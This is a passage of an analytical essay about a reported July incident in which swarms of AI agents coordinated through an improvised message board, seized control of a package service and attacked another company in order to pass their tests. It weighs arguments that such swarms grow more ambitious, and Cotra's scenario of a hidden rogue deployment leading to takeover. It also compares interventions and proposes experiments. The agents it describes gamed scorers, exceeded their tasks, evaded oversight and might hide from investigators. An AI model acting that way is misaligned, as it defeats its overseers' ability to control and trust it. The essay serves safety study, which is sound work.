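A destructive group may not need a hostile AI in charge. The newsletter essay *AI: the swarm is here* argues that the July agents needed an objective, useful abilities, weaknesses to exploit and a way to share information, but no commander that understood the whole operation. Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, worries in *Import AI 471* that such a swarm can change its own goals, and that AI systems coordinate better and much faster than people.

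Anderson argues that swarms will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. His argument has three parts, which he calls formation, drift and selection. He says its core loosely follows a post by Hu and Mallen on how agent swarms could lead indirectly to a takeover.

*Formation* is about which agents look for help. An agent with an ambitious goal needs more computing power, intelligence and access, so it is less likely to succeed alone and more likely to recruit others.

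Suppose 20 of 1,000 agents have very ambitious goals and get stuck 90% of the time, while the other 980 have ordinary tasks and get stuck 20% of the time. If all the stuck agents band together, the group has 18 ambitious members and 196 ordinary ones, so the ambitious share rises from 2% to 8%. If better models get stuck on ordinary tasks only 1% of the time, just ten ordinary agents join, and the ambitious share is almost two thirds. This supports Anderson's claim that the effect should grow as models improve. But the group shrinks from 214 agents to 28, so it would have to recruit agents that don't need its help.

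In July, agents got stuck mainly because their tasks were impossible. OpenAI's figures imply that a task no model had ever solved was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up on the message board. The attack therefore supports the idea that stuck agents form groups, but it provides little evidence about ambition.

*Drift* is about what happens once a group of agents exists. If agents occasionally pick up new goals, ambitious goals may spread furthest because they give agents more reason to seek influence. Anderson calls this part more speculative and notes that the July swarm kept to the modest aim of passing its tests.

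The agents' methods became more ambitious, but their aims changed much less. According to OpenAI's chronology, the first post on an improvised message board, on May 12, was a request for a file missing from a test. By June 26, agents had administrator control of the package service, and two weeks later they were attacking another company. Wijk and colleagues had AI helpers classify why 100 agents joined the attack. By that classification, about 60 mainly wanted to learn about the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records.

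A few agents wanted abilities that had no clear use for their own task. One reasoned that general capabilities could benefit its peers. Agents that began to gather access and tools as ends in themselves would be drifting in the way Anderson describes.

An ambitious goal can spread only if other agents adopt it. Hundreds of agents joined the attack on Hugging Face because it served an aim they already had. A plan to take over OpenAI would have done little to help an agent that was only trying to get a passing mark. Anderson acknowledges that nobody knows whether ambitious goals spread more readily than modest ones when agents try equally hard to spread them.

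*Selection* occurs when a company shuts down the swarms it notices. Those that remain will tend to be more persistent and harder to detect, and Anderson infers that they will also be more ambitious. He cites the return of the message board after OpenAI erased the old one.

The agent that started the main July board reinvented the idea, probably because its model had picked up the habit in training. Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) instead describes the swarm as handing its efforts on to two later generations of agents, which is not how this board began.

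Training can therefore preserve a habit after every agent that had it is gone. Anderson expects later models' training data to include accounts of the July attack, though he does not expect this to have a large effect. The argument that persistence leads to ambition is weaker, because a group can be very persistent in pursuing something trivial. Anderson calls the evidence from the attack mixed, but he expects all three mechanisms to get stronger as models become more capable.

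### How close was the July attack to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, gave a much more alarming interpretation in her own post. She had expected a few agents that had separately broken out of their test environments to steal answers. In typical public cases from six months earlier, a single agent had edited a test or opened an answer file. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked together on projects that outlasted individual agents. Compared with those earlier cases, she wrote, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

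Cotra thinks another jump of this size could motivate agents to set up a *rogue deployment*, a hidden group that keeps running inside an AI company without permission. She expects leading models to be capable of this, but not of a takeover, by about the end of February 2027. The hidden group could weaken the company's security and draw in newer, more capable models. It might gradually gain control of the company as people handed more work to AI. If governments and armed forces depended on the same systems by then, it could seize power over them too.

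Her 50% is an impression of distance, not a probability, and nobody has a scale for measuring that distance. She also extrapolates from two moments half a year apart. The swarm in her scenario would have to keep more capable newcomers loyal to its aims, which is the problem Salib describes. The July agents never had to solve that problem because most ran on the same model and had the same goal.

OpenAI describes the attack as an "outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that led agents away from their goals. It estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, researchers who have long doubted that AI will escape human control, also see less reason for alarm. According to The Indian Express, they point out that the agents were still trying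 to complete their assigned tasks, that people could intervene, and that there is little evidence of persistent goals. But they have revised some of their views, because companies applied basic controls less well than the two had expected and agents have become better at exploiting weak ones.

Others object to the way people talk about the attack. In *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport criticises commentators who described the swarms as secret civilisations. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Vivek Haldar calls the attack a systems problem more than an alignment problem and would prefer accounts that read like crash reports. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) borrows the term "normal accident", which refers to a failure that is almost inevitable in a complex, tightly connected system.

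These are useful correctives, but the attack was less unusual than OpenAI suggests. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also took over an outside wiki and used it to share tips on cheating in tests. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour, and copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had also coordinated without permission. Impossible tasks explain why the July agents looked for another way to pass, but not why so few stopped when they recognised that the attack was outside their task.

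Cotra and her critics mostly agree about what happened in July but disagree about whether agents' aims will grow along with their abilities. The attack provides evidence mainly about abilities.

### Where to intervene

Removing a hostile central AI is the natural response if its sub-agents act only on its orders, because they will do nothing once it is gone. Removing it is much less useful when the sub-agents have their own reasons to continue. The July attack, for instance, went on after its leading coordinators had stopped.

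Cutting the shared channel makes more sense if the danger comes from sharing discoveries. Suppose each of 700 agents has a 1-in-1,000 chance per day of finding a way into a company's systems. The chance that at least one succeeds on a given day is about 50%. If the agents are isolated, an average of 0.7 of them get in per day. If the first to succeed can tell all the others at once, the average is about 350. Cutting the channel doesn't prevent the first break-in, but it reduces the average number of agents that get in by a factor of about 500.

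However, agents may find another channel, such as a new message board or the wiki. OpenAI has since removed the package service from the test environment and is adding several independent barriers between its agents and the internet. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports researchers' warning that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

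The third defence is to change how sub-agents are inclined to behave. OpenAI's training against unauthorised instructions is one example, and the company also plans to set thresholds for intervening when bad behaviour increases during training. This approach could work even when agents find a new channel. It is also the best of the three defences against a hostile central AI, which is unlikely to remove itself or cut its own lines of command. Sub-agents that refuse illegitimate orders could still obstruct it, unless it could retrain them. But one mistake in training affects every copy, and an agent may learn to hide a bad habit instead of losing it.

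People can also act before they know which explanation is right. Under its new rules, OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Stopping every run ends the agents' work whether a leader, a channel or a shared disposition is driving it. It means losing some useful research, but it would have prevented the July attack if OpenAI had done it when the first warnings came.

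### Evidence that would settle the dispute

To compare the three interventions, researchers could set up many similar groups of agents in a sealed environment, then remove the coordinators from some, cut the channel in others, and retrain the agents in the rest. They could measure how much unauthorised work each remaining agent does. If removing coordinators made little difference but retraining ended most of the work, the agents' dispositions would matter more than their leaders.

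Other tests could separate a swarm with narrow aims from one whose ambition is growing:

| Test | Expected if aims are narrow | Expected if ambition grows |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agents a shared channel but only solvable tasks | Groups rarely form | Groups still form |
| Convince every agent that it has passed | The group breaks up | The group finds new aims |
| Replace the members several times | Aims stay about the same | Later members want more control |
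| Order everyone to stop | Nearly all stop | Some try to prevent it |

The second test is probably the most informative. The July agents believed that a scorer would reject their answers, so they always had a reason to continue. If they were attacking only to pass that check and had learned that it didn't exist, they should have stopped within hours.

To test Salib's argument, researchers could instead let an agent hand a long project to a more capable model, and vary how much evidence the agent has that the model shares its goal. An agent that behaved as Salib expects would refuse, or insist on checking the model first. If the agent handed over the project as readily as PHASEONE10841 did, its own alignment problem would do little to restrain it.

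Reassuring results would be weaker evidence if the agents recognised they were being tested. Cotra thinks the July agents could easily have hidden more from people if they had been trying to fool investigators instead of a scorer. A more capable swarm might hide more, and its records could then look much like those of agents with narrow aims.
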